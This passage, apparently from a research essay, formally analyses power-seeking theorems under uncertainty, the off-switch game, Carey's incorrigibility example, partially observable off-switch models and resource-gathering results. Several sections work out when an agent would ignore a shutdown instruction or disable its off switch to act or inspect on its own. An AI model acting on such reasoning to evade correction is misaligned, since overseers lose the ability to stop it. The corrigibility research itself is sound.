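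Gallow adds that a bias towards choices that *allow* more choices is different from a bias towards choices that *guarantee* them. In his example, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing opens up more plans, so an agent with random desires tends to play. If there are at most two rounds, and the agent's utilities for the two possible deaths and three possible ways of surviving are independent and normally distributed, it plays the first round about 64 per cent of the time, compared with two thirds if the gun were empty. A small risk of losing the later choices makes little difference because an agent with random desires is as likely to want death as any other outcome.

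### A hub with unreliable labels

The theorems on known dynamics cover more than the special case of independent, symmetric utilities, since they hold in every orbit of reward functions. A small example is enough to test whether this is also true for an agent that is unsure which action does what.

Suppose an agent can go to a hub or take an exit whose result is certain. The hub has two doors, each leading to a different room that the agent can never leave. Each door has a label saying which room it leads to, and the labels are either both right, with probability *q*, or both wrong. Let *q* be at least 1/2, since otherwise the agent should read them the other way round. The agent cannot stay in the hub or check the labels, and only the final place matters.

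Let *x* and *y* be the rewards of the two rooms and *z* the reward of the exit. The agent follows the label for the better room, so the hub is worth

$$q\max(x,y)+(1-q)\min(x,y)$$

With independent uniform rewards between 0 and 1, the chance that *z* is below any given value is equal to that value. The probability that the agent prefers the hub is therefore the hub's average value. The larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3 and the smaller 1/3, which gives

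$$\frac{2q}{3}+\frac{1-q}{3}=\frac{1+q}{3}$$

This is 2/3 with reliable labels, as in the counting argument, and 1/2 with useless labels (*q* = 1/2). In the second case, the hub still leads to two rooms and the exit to one, but the agent has only one lottery available at the hub, so the hub has no advantage left.

The orbits show how this happens. Call the three rewards *a*, *b* and *c*, from highest to lowest, with no ties. There are six ways to assign them. In the two where the exit has *a*, the agent takes the exit. In the two where the exit has *c*, it goes to the hub. The remaining two decide the majority. There the exit has *b*, while the hub offers *a* with probability *q* and *c* otherwise, so the hub is better only if

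$$q>\frac{b-c}{a-c}$$

The hub wins four of the six assignments above this threshold, and the exit wins four below it. With rewards of 1, 0.3 and 0, the threshold is 0.3, so the hub wins the majority even when the labels are useless. With the earlier rewards of 1, 0.95 and 0, the threshold is 0.95, so the hub did not win the majority even with a known 90 per cent chance of reaching the chosen room.

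When three rewards are independent and uniform, the middle one is equally likely to be anywhere between the other two. The threshold is then below *q* with probability *q*, so the hub wins the majority in a fraction *q* of the orbits. This agrees with the earlier formula, since (4/6)*q* + (2/6)(1 − *q*) = (1 + *q*)/3.

| Reliability of the labels, *q* | Share of orbits in which the hub wins the majority | Probability that the agent prefers the hub |
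|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.667 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 0.633 |
| 0.75 | 75% | 0.583 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.500 |

By this measure the tendency weakens gradually, but the theorem fails as soon as the labels are less than perfectly reliable, because it requires the hub to do at least as well as the exit in every orbit. Suppose the rewards are 1, 1 and 0, which have three distinct assignments. If the exit has the 0, the hub is better. In the other two, the exit is worth 1 and the hub is worth only *q*, so the exit wins two of the three for every *q* below 1, even if the chance of a wrong label is one in a million. With perfectly reliable labels, these two assignments are ties and the "for most" claim holds.

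With rewards of 1, 0 and 0, the hub is instead the better choice in two of the three assignments at any *q*, since even a small chance of 1 is better than a certain 0. An unreliable hub is good enough for an agent that wants one particular outcome and would otherwise get nothing, but not for an agent that would be happy almost anywhere and mainly wants to avoid one bad place. This is close to the example in which Tarsney found that no ranking of positions by power could predict the choice.

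The result does not depend on choosing particular reward assignments. Turner and colleagues note that a distribution with independent, identically distributed rewards has an orbit with only one member, because permuting the states leaves it unchanged. Any "for most" claim must therefore hold for every such distribution. Suppose that each of the three places independently has a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The exit is strictly better when its reward is 1 and at least one room's reward is 0, which has probability 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.171. The hub is strictly better when the exit's reward is 0 and at least one room's reward is 1, which has probability 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099. These probabilities are the same for every *q* strictly between 0 and 1. Gallow's guarantee of at least even odds does not apply, because these rewards are not symmetric around their mean.

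The exit is certain while the rooms are not, but the comparison comes out the same if an attempt to exit sometimes fails and leaves the agent in the hub. The same was true of the attempt to reach the lobby that could end in shutdown. The hub's side would offer a guarantee if the agent could stay in the hub for good, since the hub would then be a sure destination of the kind described earlier.

Adding more rooms helps less than one might expect. Suppose that the hub leads to *n* rooms, and that the agent reaches the one it wants with probability *q* and is otherwise equally likely to end up in any of the rest. With uniform rewards, the best room averages *n*/(*n* + 1) and the others average half as much, so the agent prefers the hub with probability

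$$\frac{n}{n+1}\cdot\frac{1+q}{2}$$

With a hundred rooms and a one-in-five chance of reaching the right one, the expected reward is about 0.59, compared with 0.67 for two rooms with reliable labels. No number of rooms can match those two unless the agent reaches its target more than a third of the time.

### Getting options back by trial

The agent at the hub chooses only once, so a wrong belief about the doors hurts it as much as bad luck would. An agent that can try again can correct its beliefs.

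Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a region with four places. Inside the region it has four actions, each with a fixed destination, but it has no idea which action leads where. It knows the reward of each place and recognises each one on arrival. Once inside the region, it can never shut down. The agent is very patient, so only its long-run average reward matters.

If the agent can move freely between the four places, it can try actions until it reaches the place with the highest reward, then stay there. The search takes at most four steps, so it does not affect the long-run average reward. The agent therefore gets the best of the four rewards, as an informed agent would. If the rewards for shutdown and the four places are independent and uniform, the agent prefers the region with probability 4/5, the chance that shutdown is not the best of the five.

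If the four places are instead absorbing, the agent still learns where an action leads when it tries one, but by then it can't use the information. All four actions look the same beforehand, so the region is worth the average of the four rewards. By symmetry, this average is as likely to be above the shutdown reward as below it, so the agent prefers the region with probability 1/2.

An informed agent would prefer the region with probability 4/5 in both cases, because it needs only one move to reach its favourite place and never has to leave. When the dynamics are known, absorbing and reversible places count equally. The difference under unknown dynamics also appears in single orbits.

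| Rewards assigned to shutdown and the four places | Informed agent, or learner that can move freely | Learner when the places are absorbing |
|---|---|---|
| One 1 and four 0s | Region better in 4, shutdown in 1 | Region better in 4, shutdown in 1 |
| Four 1s and one 0 | Region better in 1, tie in 4 | Region better in 1, shutdown in 4 |
| Independent and uniform | Region better with probability 4/5 | Region better with probability 1/2 |

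The averaged visit distributions explain the middle column. A learner that can move freely can end up in any of the four places, whichever action leads there, by searching until it finds that place and then staying. The region therefore contains four copies of shutdown's long-run distribution, and in every orbit at least four reward functions strictly favour the region for each one that strictly favours shutdown. If the places are absorbing, every policy gives the same averaged distribution, with a quarter of the weight on each place, so the region contains no copy of shutdown's distribution.

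So reversibility, rather than the number of end states, determines how often the uninformed agent chooses a region. It would still choose a region with a thousand absorbing places only half the time, less often than the region with four places that it can leave. An informed agent would prefer the region with a thousand absorbing places to shutdown with probability 1000/1001.

Reversibility can also be partial. Suppose that, when the agent tries to leave a place, it succeeds with probability *ρ* and is otherwise stuck there for good. It is equally likely to find its favourite place on the first, second, third or fourth try, and needs to escape once before each further try. The probability that it ends up there is

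$$g=\frac{1+\rho+\rho^2+\rho^3}{4}$$

If it fails, it is equally likely to be stuck in any of the other three. This is the same problem as a four-room hub with labels of reliability *g*, so by the earlier formula, the agent prefers the region with probability 4/5 × (1 + *g*)/2.

| Chance of being able to leave a place, *ρ* | Chance of ending up in the favourite, *g* | Probability of preferring the region |
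|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | at least 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | at least 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 |

The two middle figures are minimums because the agent could do better by settling for its second choice instead of risking another move. Most of the gain comes at high values of *ρ*. At *ρ* = 0.5, the agent recovers less than a third of what it lost by not knowing the labels, because finding the favourite may take three escapes in a row.

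Impatience has a similar effect on an agent that can always leave. With a discount rate γ, the time the agent takes to find its favourite place lowers the region's value, and the same formula applies with γ in place of *ρ*. At γ = 0.9 the probability is again at least 0.74. At γ = 0.99 it is at least 0.794, so four unknown actions reduce the probability very little when the agent is patient.

In a large region, the agent does better to settle for a good place than to hold out for its favourite. With a thousand places and γ = 0.99, it should settle in the first place it finds with a reward above about 0.91. Entering the region is worth roughly the same amount, because settling and searching are equally good at that threshold. The uninformed agent therefore prefers the region to shutdown about 91 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent for an informed one. If it can move freely, the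 agent gets most of the benefit of a large region long before it has learned how the region works.

This holds only if what the agent learns stays true. If the actions were reshuffled after every step, a successful move would not help the agent predict the next one. In the long run, an agent that could not stay in place would then get the average of the four rewards, and the probability would return to 1/2, even though the agent could leave every place it visited.

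The agent also needs a way to practise without its mistakes being final. In Turner and colleagues' example, the five final states are absorbing, and the agent reaches the middle stage of knowledge because it can practise in a simulator and start again. Without the simulator, its first attempt in the real environment is final. An agent that knows everything does better in the right-hand state, and one that has only practised does better in the left-hand state, but an agent without either advantage has no reason to prefer one over the other, because in both it picks its next action blindly and can expect the average reward of 1/2.

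## Whether the mixture is over environments or over reward functions

The three positions involve different kinds of uncertainty. In the counting argument, the agent knows its reward function, but the person studying the agent does not. At the two doors, the agent knows its reward function but not where its actions lead. The hub with unreliable labels involves both kinds of uncertainty, because the agent is unsure of the labels and an observer is unsure of the agent's rewards.

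### Averaging before or after choosing

There are four cases, depending on who is unsure and about what.

| Who is unsure | About what | Order of the calculation | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| An observer | The rewards | Find the best plan for each reward function, then average | POWER |
| An observer | The dynamics | Find the best plan in each environment, then average | The average return of an informed agent |
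| The agent | The rewards | Average each plan's value over reward functions, then choose | A robot that does not know what its owner wants |
| The agent | The dynamics | Average each plan's value over environments, then choose | The Bayes-optimal policy |

Turner and colleagues describe the reward distribution in their theorems as "our prior beliefs about the agent's reward function". Each possible agent picks the plan that is best for its own rewards, and the observer averages afterwards. A Bayes-optimal agent has to settle on one policy for all the environments it considers possible, so it averages first:

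$$\text{POWER: }\;\mathbb{E}_{r}\Big[\max_{\pi} f^{\pi}\cdot r\Big]\qquad\quad\text{Bayes-optimal: }\;\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[f^{\pi}_{\mu}\cdot r\Big]$$

(The expression for POWER leaves out the present state's reward and the scaling factor.)

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. One path leads to a room it can never leave. The other leads to a corridor with two doors, each leading to another room it can never leave. The rooms are red, green and blue, and only the room where the agent ends up matters.

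To an observer who knows the building but not the agent's tastes, the rewards 3, 2 and 1 could be assigned to the rooms in any of six ways. An agent that knows its rewards takes the corridor in four of the six. The count is the same when the rewards are fixed at 3 for red, 2 for green and 1 for blue, and the rooms can be in any of six arrangements, as long as the agent knows the arrangement.

If the agent starts out not knowing the arrangement and considers all six equally likely, its choice depends on when it finds out.

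| When the agent finds out | What it does at the fork | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fork | Takes the corridor in four of the six arrangements | 3 |
| In the corridor | Takes the corridor in all six | 2.67 |
| Never | Has no preference | 2 |

An agent that finds out in the corridor which room is behind each door can choose the better of the two. The pair is equally likely to be red and green, red and blue, or green and blue, so the agent expects (3 + 3 + 2)/3, or about 2.67. An agent that never finds out expects only 2 from either door, the same as the average value of the room at the end of the direct path.

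The table would be the same if the agent knew the building but not which of the six reward assignments it had. The averages depend on when the agent finds out, and they fall in the same order as those of the informed agent, the Bayes-optimal agent and the best fixed plan in the earlier two-step example. The counting argument concerns an agent that finds out before the fork, while quasi-option value comes from the difference between finding out in the corridor and never finding out.

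### Rearranging the environment instead of the rewards

The match between rewards and rooms in this example is an instance of a general fact. Let φ be a permutation of the states that leaves the present state *s* where it is. Apply it to the rewards, so that φ(*x*) gets the reward that *x* had, and to the dynamics, so that an action that led from *x* to *y* now leads from φ(*x*) to φ(*y*) with the same probability. Only the names of the states have changed. If *Q*(*a*; *P*, *r*) is the value of starting with action *a* and then acting optimally, under dynamics *P* and rewards *r*, then

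$$Q(a;\varphi P,\varphi r)=Q(a;P,r)\quad\text{and therefore}\quad Q(a;P,\varphi r)=Q(a;\varphi^{-1}P,r)$$

The right-hand equation says that permuting the rewards in a fixed environment has the same effect as rearranging the environment for fixed rewards. As φ runs through all the permutations, so does its inverse. Action *a* therefore beats action *a′* under exactly as many permutations of the rewards as rearrangements of the environment. (A permutation that moves the present state's label as well works the same way, provided the agent's starting point moves with it.)

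So a theorem about most reward functions is also a theorem about most environments. If most permutations of an agent's rewards favour staying on, then an agent with any one of those reward functions would stay on in most rearrangements of its world. This requires the agent to know which rearrangement it is in, because *Q* assumes optimal play in a known environment. The equivalence therefore extends the counting argument to cases where an observer doesn't know the dynamics, but not to cases where the agent itself doesn't.

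For that agent, the tendency can vanish. Suppose it knows the shape of its environment but not which state is where, so it has a uniform prior over all the relabellings that leave *s* in place. Suppose also that it learns nothing, so its plan is a fixed list of actions. If the plan has visit distribution *f* in one environment, it has the relabelled distribution φ*f* in another. Averaging over all the relabellings spreads the visits evenly over the *n* other states:

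$$\bar f(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{y\neq s}f(y)\qquad\text{for every state }x\neq s$$

A plan that never returns to *s* spends one visit there and γ/(1 − γ) discounted visits elsewhere. Its value is therefore

$$r(s)+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\bar r$$

where *r̄* is the average reward of the other states. Nothing in this formula depends on the plan. Going straight into an absorbing state is worth exactly as much as entering a region with a thousand rooms. Plans that come back to *s* can differ, and the agent prefers them if *s* is better than average. In that case it has a reason to stay put, which is different from a reason to keep options open.

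A uniform prior over all relabellings is extreme because it includes worlds in which the off switch opens a workshop and the workshop door turns the agent off. An agent that knows where shutdown is, and is uncertain only about the other outcomes, compares the reward of shutdown with the average reward of those outcomes.

An agent that knows its rewards but not its dynamics can learn by moving around, because it sees where each action takes it and knows what that place is worth. If it instead knows its dynamics but not its rewards, it can already predict where it will arrive, so moving around teaches it nothing unless it can observe rewards. For example, if an agent can move freely among four places, it can find its favourite by trial when only the dynamics are unknown. When only the rewards are unknown, it can expect no more than the average until somebody tells it what the places are worth.

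### An agent that does not know its own rewards

Uncertainty about rewards gives an agent no reason to keep its options open if it will never learn more about them. A plan's value is linear in the rewards, so its average value over many reward functions equals its value under the average reward function. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) describe it as well known that an agent in an MDP can replace its uncertainty about rewards with their mean and behave exactly as before. They add that this holds only if the agent cannot learn more about its rewards.

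The economist David Kreps studied what changes when learning is possible. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers a person who chooses a menu now and one item from it later. The person considers every menu at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it, and may strictly prefer the union of two menus to either one alone. Kreps proves a representation theorem in which such a person chooses as if unsure of their own future tastes. In its additive form, the value of a menu *A* is

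$$v(A)=\sum_k m_k\,\max_{x\in A}U_k(x)$$

where *m_k* is the probability of having taste *k* and *U_k* is the utility function that goes with it.

Suppose a diner will want fish with probability 0.6 and steak otherwise, and gets 1 for the right dish and 0 for the wrong one. A menu with only fish is worth 0.6, one with only steak is worth 0.4, and one with both is worth 1. If the diner were certain to want fish, adding steak to a menu that already had fish would add no value.

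POWER has the same form as Kreps's formula if the menu items are visit distributions and the tastes are reward functions. Kreps's chooser is uncertain about its own future tastes, which gives it a reason to want a longer menu. But in Turner and colleagues' theorems, the distribution over reward functions can represent an observer's uncertainty about an agent that knows its own reward function and so needs only one item on the menu.

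A preference for long menus does not show what a person is unsure about. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, points out that earlier models of this kind cannot separate tastes from beliefs. Doubling the utilities that go with a taste and halving its probability leaves the relative values of all menus unchanged, so a small chance of wanting steak badly is indistinguishable from a larger chance of wanting it mildly. The published version, *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013), obtains unique beliefs by letting choices among menus depend on objective states, under a condition about which states are relevant. A diner who knows their tastes but won't learn which dish is fresh until they are at the table would choose among menus in the same way as a diner unsure of their tastes. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective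 State Space*, note that Kreps later reinterpreted his own model as one of unforeseen contingencies.

An agent that doesn't know the dynamics may also be unsure which menu it will get. Nehring (1999) studies choices that lead to different menus depending on the state of the world, and characterises a preference for "more opportunities in expectation". For the diner, a road that leads to the two-dish restaurant with probability 0.7, and otherwise to a closed door, is worth 0.7, which is better than a guaranteed fish restaurant worth 0.6. If the probability falls to 0.5, the diner should choose the fish restaurant.

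Alexander Turner later proved a result in which POWER is part of the agent's own decision. It appears in his dissertation, Turner (2022), *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, and in Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*. In its setting, an assistant sees the state of the world but does not know its true reward function. At some random time a human reveals the whole function, and the assistant acts optimally for it from then on. For example, a driver waiting for a passenger can drive to a spot from which many likely destinations are easy to reach.

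Suppose that, at each step, the assistant has a probability *p* of learning the reward function before it acts. If it learns the function in state *s*, it can expect the average of the optimal values there. Otherwise it collects the average reward and moves on. Its problem is therefore an ordinary MDP with discount rate (1 − *p*)γ and the reward

$$R'(s)=(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[R(s)]+p\,\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s)]$$

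Substituting the definition of POWER makes the exchange rate explicit:

$$R'(s)=\mathbb{E}[R(s)]+\frac{p\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\text{POWER}(s)$$

At γ = 0.9, a 10% chance of learning the reward at each step gives POWER a weight of 0.9, compared with a weight of 1 for average reward. With a 1% chance, POWER's weight falls to 0.09.

For example, suppose the assistant can either settle in an absorbing state with expected reward 0.55 or go to a pair of states it can move between freely, whose rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The pair has an average reward of only 0.5, but its POWER is 2/3. At γ = 0.9, the assistant should choose the pair if *p* is above about 0.05.

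If every state has the same average reward, as when rewards are independent draws from one distribution, only POWER matters. POWER therefore predicts this agent's choices better than those of informed agents. In Turner and colleagues' counterexample with overlapping final states, only a third of informed agents choose the action with more POWER. A patient agent that will learn its rewards just after its first move always chooses that action, because it cares about the mean of what it could achieve, which POWER measures.

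The result depends on the assumption that the human reveals the reward function at a time unaffected by anything the assistant does. Turner warns that in a shared environment an agent that maximises its own POWER may prevent people from correcting it, or may wander too far for them to reach it. The agent would then keep many options open but lose the information that would make them useful.

### Leaving a human in charge

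Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but is not sure what that is. The human has information about this that the robot lacks. The robot has one possible action, whose utility *U* for the human is unknown to the robot. It can take the action at once, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

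A rational human who knows *U* lets the robot go ahead only if *U* is positive, so waiting is worth the average of max(*U*, 0). The gain over the best alternative is

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],0\}\;\ge\;0$$

This is the same expression as the quasi-option value of undeveloped land, for the case in which preserving the land brings nothing. With the same payoffs as in the land example, 6 or −4 at even odds, acting at once is worth 1 and waiting is worth 3. The gain is strictly positive whenever the robot thinks that *U* might be positive and might be negative. (The robot has to be able to wait for free. If waiting cost more than 2 here, it would act at once.)

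In Kreps's terms, acting at once and switching off are each a menu with one item, while waiting keeps both items on the menu. The robot leaves the choice to the human because the human knows which item is better. A robot that disables its off switch therefore gives up a useful option here, although shutdown usually counts as the loss of every option.

Waiting for the human can be better for the robot only if the human's decision depends on *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a person pressing the switch with lightning hitting the robot. If the chance of a shutdown does not depend on *U*, as with lightning, waiting is never better than the better of acting and switching off, so the robot has no reason to allow a shutdown. They also consider a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The right action for the car is fairly clear, and the toddler is a poor judge of it, so the car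 should not offer the toddler an off switch.

Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whatever the value of *U*. In the example with 6 and −4, acting is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0.5 × 6 × (1 − *e*) − 0.5 × 4 × *e* = 3 − 5*e*, so the robot should wait if *e* is below 0.4. If the robot is instead 90 per cent sure that *U* is 6, acting is worth 5 and waiting is worth 5.4 − 5.8*e*, so it should wait only if *e* is below about 0.07. The threshold falls as the robot becomes more confident, and reaches zero when it is certain of *U*.

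For normally distributed beliefs with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula:

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, π′ is its slope, and *C* is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The subtracted term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. The other term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's decisions follow *U*. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that, with a human of bounded rationality, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

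Making the robot as uncertain as possible would make it less useful. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the true Bayesian posterior. Inflating the uncertainty further strengthened the incentive to wait but reduced the value, and the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that this safeguard fails when designers are most likely to need it. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the framework behind the off-switch game. In his example, an unknown parameter θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A safe course is worth 1, and a risky one is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. One system in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it calculates that the risky course is worth 54 when θ is 1.

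The faulty system is still unsure about θ and treats the human's instructions as evidence. But by its own calculation the risky course is worth at least 2 whichever value θ takes, so no evidence about θ could change its choice, and it ignores an instruction to shut down. In 5 per cent of cases, θ = 1 and the system ignores the instruction, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the game's expected value is negative whatever the human does.

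If the designers hard-code the system to obey the shutdown instruction, the human can recommend the safe course and press the button if the system takes the risky one. The human then gets 1 from a working system and 0 from a faulty one, an average of 0.9. But a faulty system will avoid the place where the button works if it can. Carey also considers rewarding the system for accepting shutdown. If the reward is large, even a working system shuts down when nobody needs it to. If the reward equals what the system would otherwise have received, a trivial benefit from avoiding the button is enough to make the system avoid it.

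Carey's example is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that the robot has correct beliefs. An agent defers only if it gives some probability to being wrong in the way the human would correct. The faulty system in the example has plenty of uncertainty, but none about the sign of its reward function. I think this makes reward uncertainty a poor substitute for a working shutdown mechanism, though it can be a useful addition to one.

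In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) gives two further reasons why an agent might not defer. It might not value learning, or it might value learning but not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. The first reason applies only to agents that are not Bayes-optimal, because a Bayes-optimal agent never assigns a negative value to free information. The second can also apply to a Bayes-optimal agent, as the example with human error shows.

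### When the agent is unsure only about the facts

In the off-switch game, the human and the robot want the same thing, but only the human knows what it is. An agent that is unsure only about its dynamics already knows what it wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an off switch could still be useful to such a robot, because the human might know a fact that the robot doesn't.

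Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) analyze this case in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. The human and the AI share a payoff that depends on the state of the world, and each sees only part of that state. If the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the AI always defers, and if the AI knows everything relevant that the human knows, there is an optimal pair in which the AI never defers.

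When the human and the AI each know something the other does not, the AI should sometimes act alone. In one example, a human wants to delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the deletion code is the old or the new type. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
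| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human can't tell which type of code the AI has. The human's best response is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Even though the human is perfectly rational and shares the AI's goal, the AI does better by sometimes bypassing the switch. Garber and colleagues also find that giving the human more information, or the AI less, can make the AI defer less often.

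So ignorance of the facts can be a reason to leave someone else in charge, but the reason depends on a shared goal. If the 6 and −4 in the earlier example are the agent's own rewards for the two places where the action might lead, a human who knows where it leads can still help, and waiting is still worth 3 − 5*e*. But *e* now includes every decision that is wrong by the agent's standards, whether the human made a mistake or wanted something else. If the human's wishes are unrelated to the agent's, *e* is 0.5 and waiting is worth 0.5, so the agent does better to act at once. A robot designed to want whatever the human wants has no such conflict.

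The agent also needs the information more than it needs the human's control. Garber and colleagues prove that if one player can communicate everything it has observed, the other can make every decision without any loss. So an agent unsure where a door leads could ask for a map and then ignore the off switch.

The agent could also find out for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list this as a limitation of their game, in which the human is the only source of information about the objective. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide whether to act. In the example, suppose the agent could give up *c* in reward to inspect the destination, and then act or switch itself off. Disabling the switch and inspecting is worth 3 − *c*, compared with 3 − 5*e* for waiting. If the human is wrong one time in ten, the agent disables the switch whenever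 *c* is less than 0.5. The problem is more serious when the uncertainty is about the dynamics, because the agent can often learn where its actions lead by watching the world, without the human's help.

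## Whether an uncertain agent gathers more resources

An agent that wants to inspect a destination before acting needs resources such as money, energy or computing time. Resources differ from options in two ways: the agent spends them to exercise options, and it usually has to give something up to get them. Standing still can keep two doors available to the agent, but it can't build up a stock of fuel that way. An agent's reason to keep options open therefore does not by itself give it a reason to gather resources, just as Thorstad's many uses for money do not give him a reason to rob a bank.

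A resource can increase what an agent is able to do and still be of no use under most reward functions. Suppose a patient agent can settle in any of four places, whose rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Three are open to it, and the fourth requires a ticket that takes one step to fetch. An agent with the ticket has a POWER of 4/5, the average of the best of four draws, while an agent that could never get one would have 3/4. But the agent fetches the ticket only if the fourth place is the best, which is true for a quarter of these reward functions. If three of the four places required the same ticket, the agent would fetch it under three quarters of them.

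Turner and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that optimal agents accumulate resources at others' expense when γ is close to 1. They say they do not yet understand formally when power-seeking policies disempower others.

Patience matters here because the agent gives up reward to get a resource before it can use it. Suppose fetching a tool takes one step, during which the agent earns nothing, and the tool raises its reward from 1 to 1.05 at every later step. Fetching it is worthwhile if 1.05γ is more than 1, so the discount factor γ has to be above about 0.95. For a very patient agent, the reward lost by fetching anything once is negligible. But an agent whose favourite place is free to enter has no use for a ticket, however patient it is.

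### Resources that pay for themselves

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, prove a result directly about gathering resources. Their model divides the universe into regions, each with its own state. At every step, the agent distributes resources from a common pool among the regions and takes an action in each. The resources assigned to a region determine which actions are available there, and those actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility is a sum of one term per region, each depending only on that region's final state. The agent knows exactly what every action does and picks the best complete plan.

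The central idea is a "cheap lunch", a plan for one region that may need resources to start but never leaves the pool smaller and at some point makes it larger. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. A cheap lunch that needs no resources to start is a "free lunch".

Suppose there is a cheap lunch in region *i*. Let *u* be the highest utility that the agent can get from all the other regions without any additional resources, and *u*⁺ what it can get from them with the resources that the cheap lunch provides. Let Δ be the largest difference that the state of region *i* can make to the agent's utility. If the agent can carry out both plans together, then every optimal plan takes resource-producing action in region *i* whenever

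$$u^{+}>u+\Delta$$

If the agent is indifferent to the region, Δ is 0, and any use for the resources elsewhere is enough to make gathering them worthwhile. If the agent has no use for them, Benson-Tilsen and Soares show only that some optimal plan gathers them, since gathering does no harm.

Their illustration is a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit to flip a bit between 0 and 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose it cares about one region, which contains three 0s, and not about a second, which contains any three bits. If it left the second region alone, it would have to burn one of the 0s in the first region to flip another, and would finish with a single 1. If it instead burns all three bits in the second region, it has enough energy to turn all three 0s into 1s. If the agent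 gives some weight to the second region too, it still interferes there, setting some of the bits to 1 and burning nearly all the rest.

Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model the Regional Allocation Model and argues that it faces the same kinds of challenge as the theorems of Turner and colleagues. Tarsney counts the separate regions and the rules for allocating resources among the assumptions that limit its generality. For an agent that does not know its dynamics, the main difficulty is identifying cheap lunches, which are plans that return at least the resources they use. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent is more or less omniscient, so it knows in advance which plans will do this. An uncertain agent can rely on their argument if a plan returns the resources it uses in every environment the agent considers possible.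 The theorem does not determine whether the agent should gamble on a solar panel that recovers the energy spent on it in some environments but never works in others.

### Saving against a risk

Economists separately argue that uncertainty itself leads people to build up reserves, a behavior they call precautionary saving. *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large* (Kimball, 1989) traces the condition for it to *Saving and Uncertainty* (Leland, 1968) and *The Effect of Uncertainty on Saving Decisions* (Sandmo, 1970).

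The simplest model has two periods. A person has wealth *w*, spends *x* now, and will spend the rest later together with an uncertain income *y*. If *u* and *v* are the utilities of spending now and later, the best *x* satisfies

$$u'(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[v'(w-x+y)\big]$$

The left side is the marginal utility of spending now, which is the value of spending one more unit. The right side is the average marginal utility of spending later. If *v′* is convex, Jensen's inequality makes that average larger when *y* is risky than when the person is sure to get its mean. An extra unit saved is then worth more, so the person saves more.

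Suppose both utilities are logarithmic, so the marginal utility of spending *z* is 1/*z*. A person with 7 units now and a certain income of 7 later saves nothing. If the later income is instead 3 or 11, with equal probability, the person saves 1 unit. That leaves 6 to spend now and either 4 or 12 later, so the marginal utility now, 1/6, equals the average of the two possible marginal utilities later, 1/4 and 1/12.

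This effect requires prudence, which Kimball measures by −*v‴*/*v″*, and not just aversion to risk. A person with quadratic utility can be strongly averse to risk, but their marginal utility is linear, so a risk that leaves average income unchanged does not change their saving. A small risk affects saving about as much as a certain loss of later income equal to half the risk's variance times prudence. In the logarithmic example, the variance is 16 and prudence at the average later spending of 8 is 2/8, so the equivalent loss is 2. The rule happens to be exact here, since a person with a certain later income of 5 would also save 1 unit.

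The result requires the savings themselves to be safe. Sandmo reconciles two older remarks by distinguishing risk to future income from risk to savings. The economist Kenneth Boulding was considering risk to income when he expected a man with an uncertain job to save more than a man with a safe one. Alfred Marshall was considering risk to savings when he wrote that peasants in earlier times had little reason to save because someone stronger might take what they had put by. A risk to income raises saving under fairly mild assumptions. A risk to savings can raise or lower saving, because it makes each saved unit less attractive but also makes a larger reserve necessary to avoid ending up with very little.

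For example, suppose an agent divides 10 units between now and later, and its stored units either all shrink by half or all grow by half, with equal probability. Without this risk, it would store 5 units. With the risk, it still stores 5 if its utility from spending *z* is log *z*, but it stores about 4.8 if the utility is √*z* and about 5.4 if it is −1/*z*.

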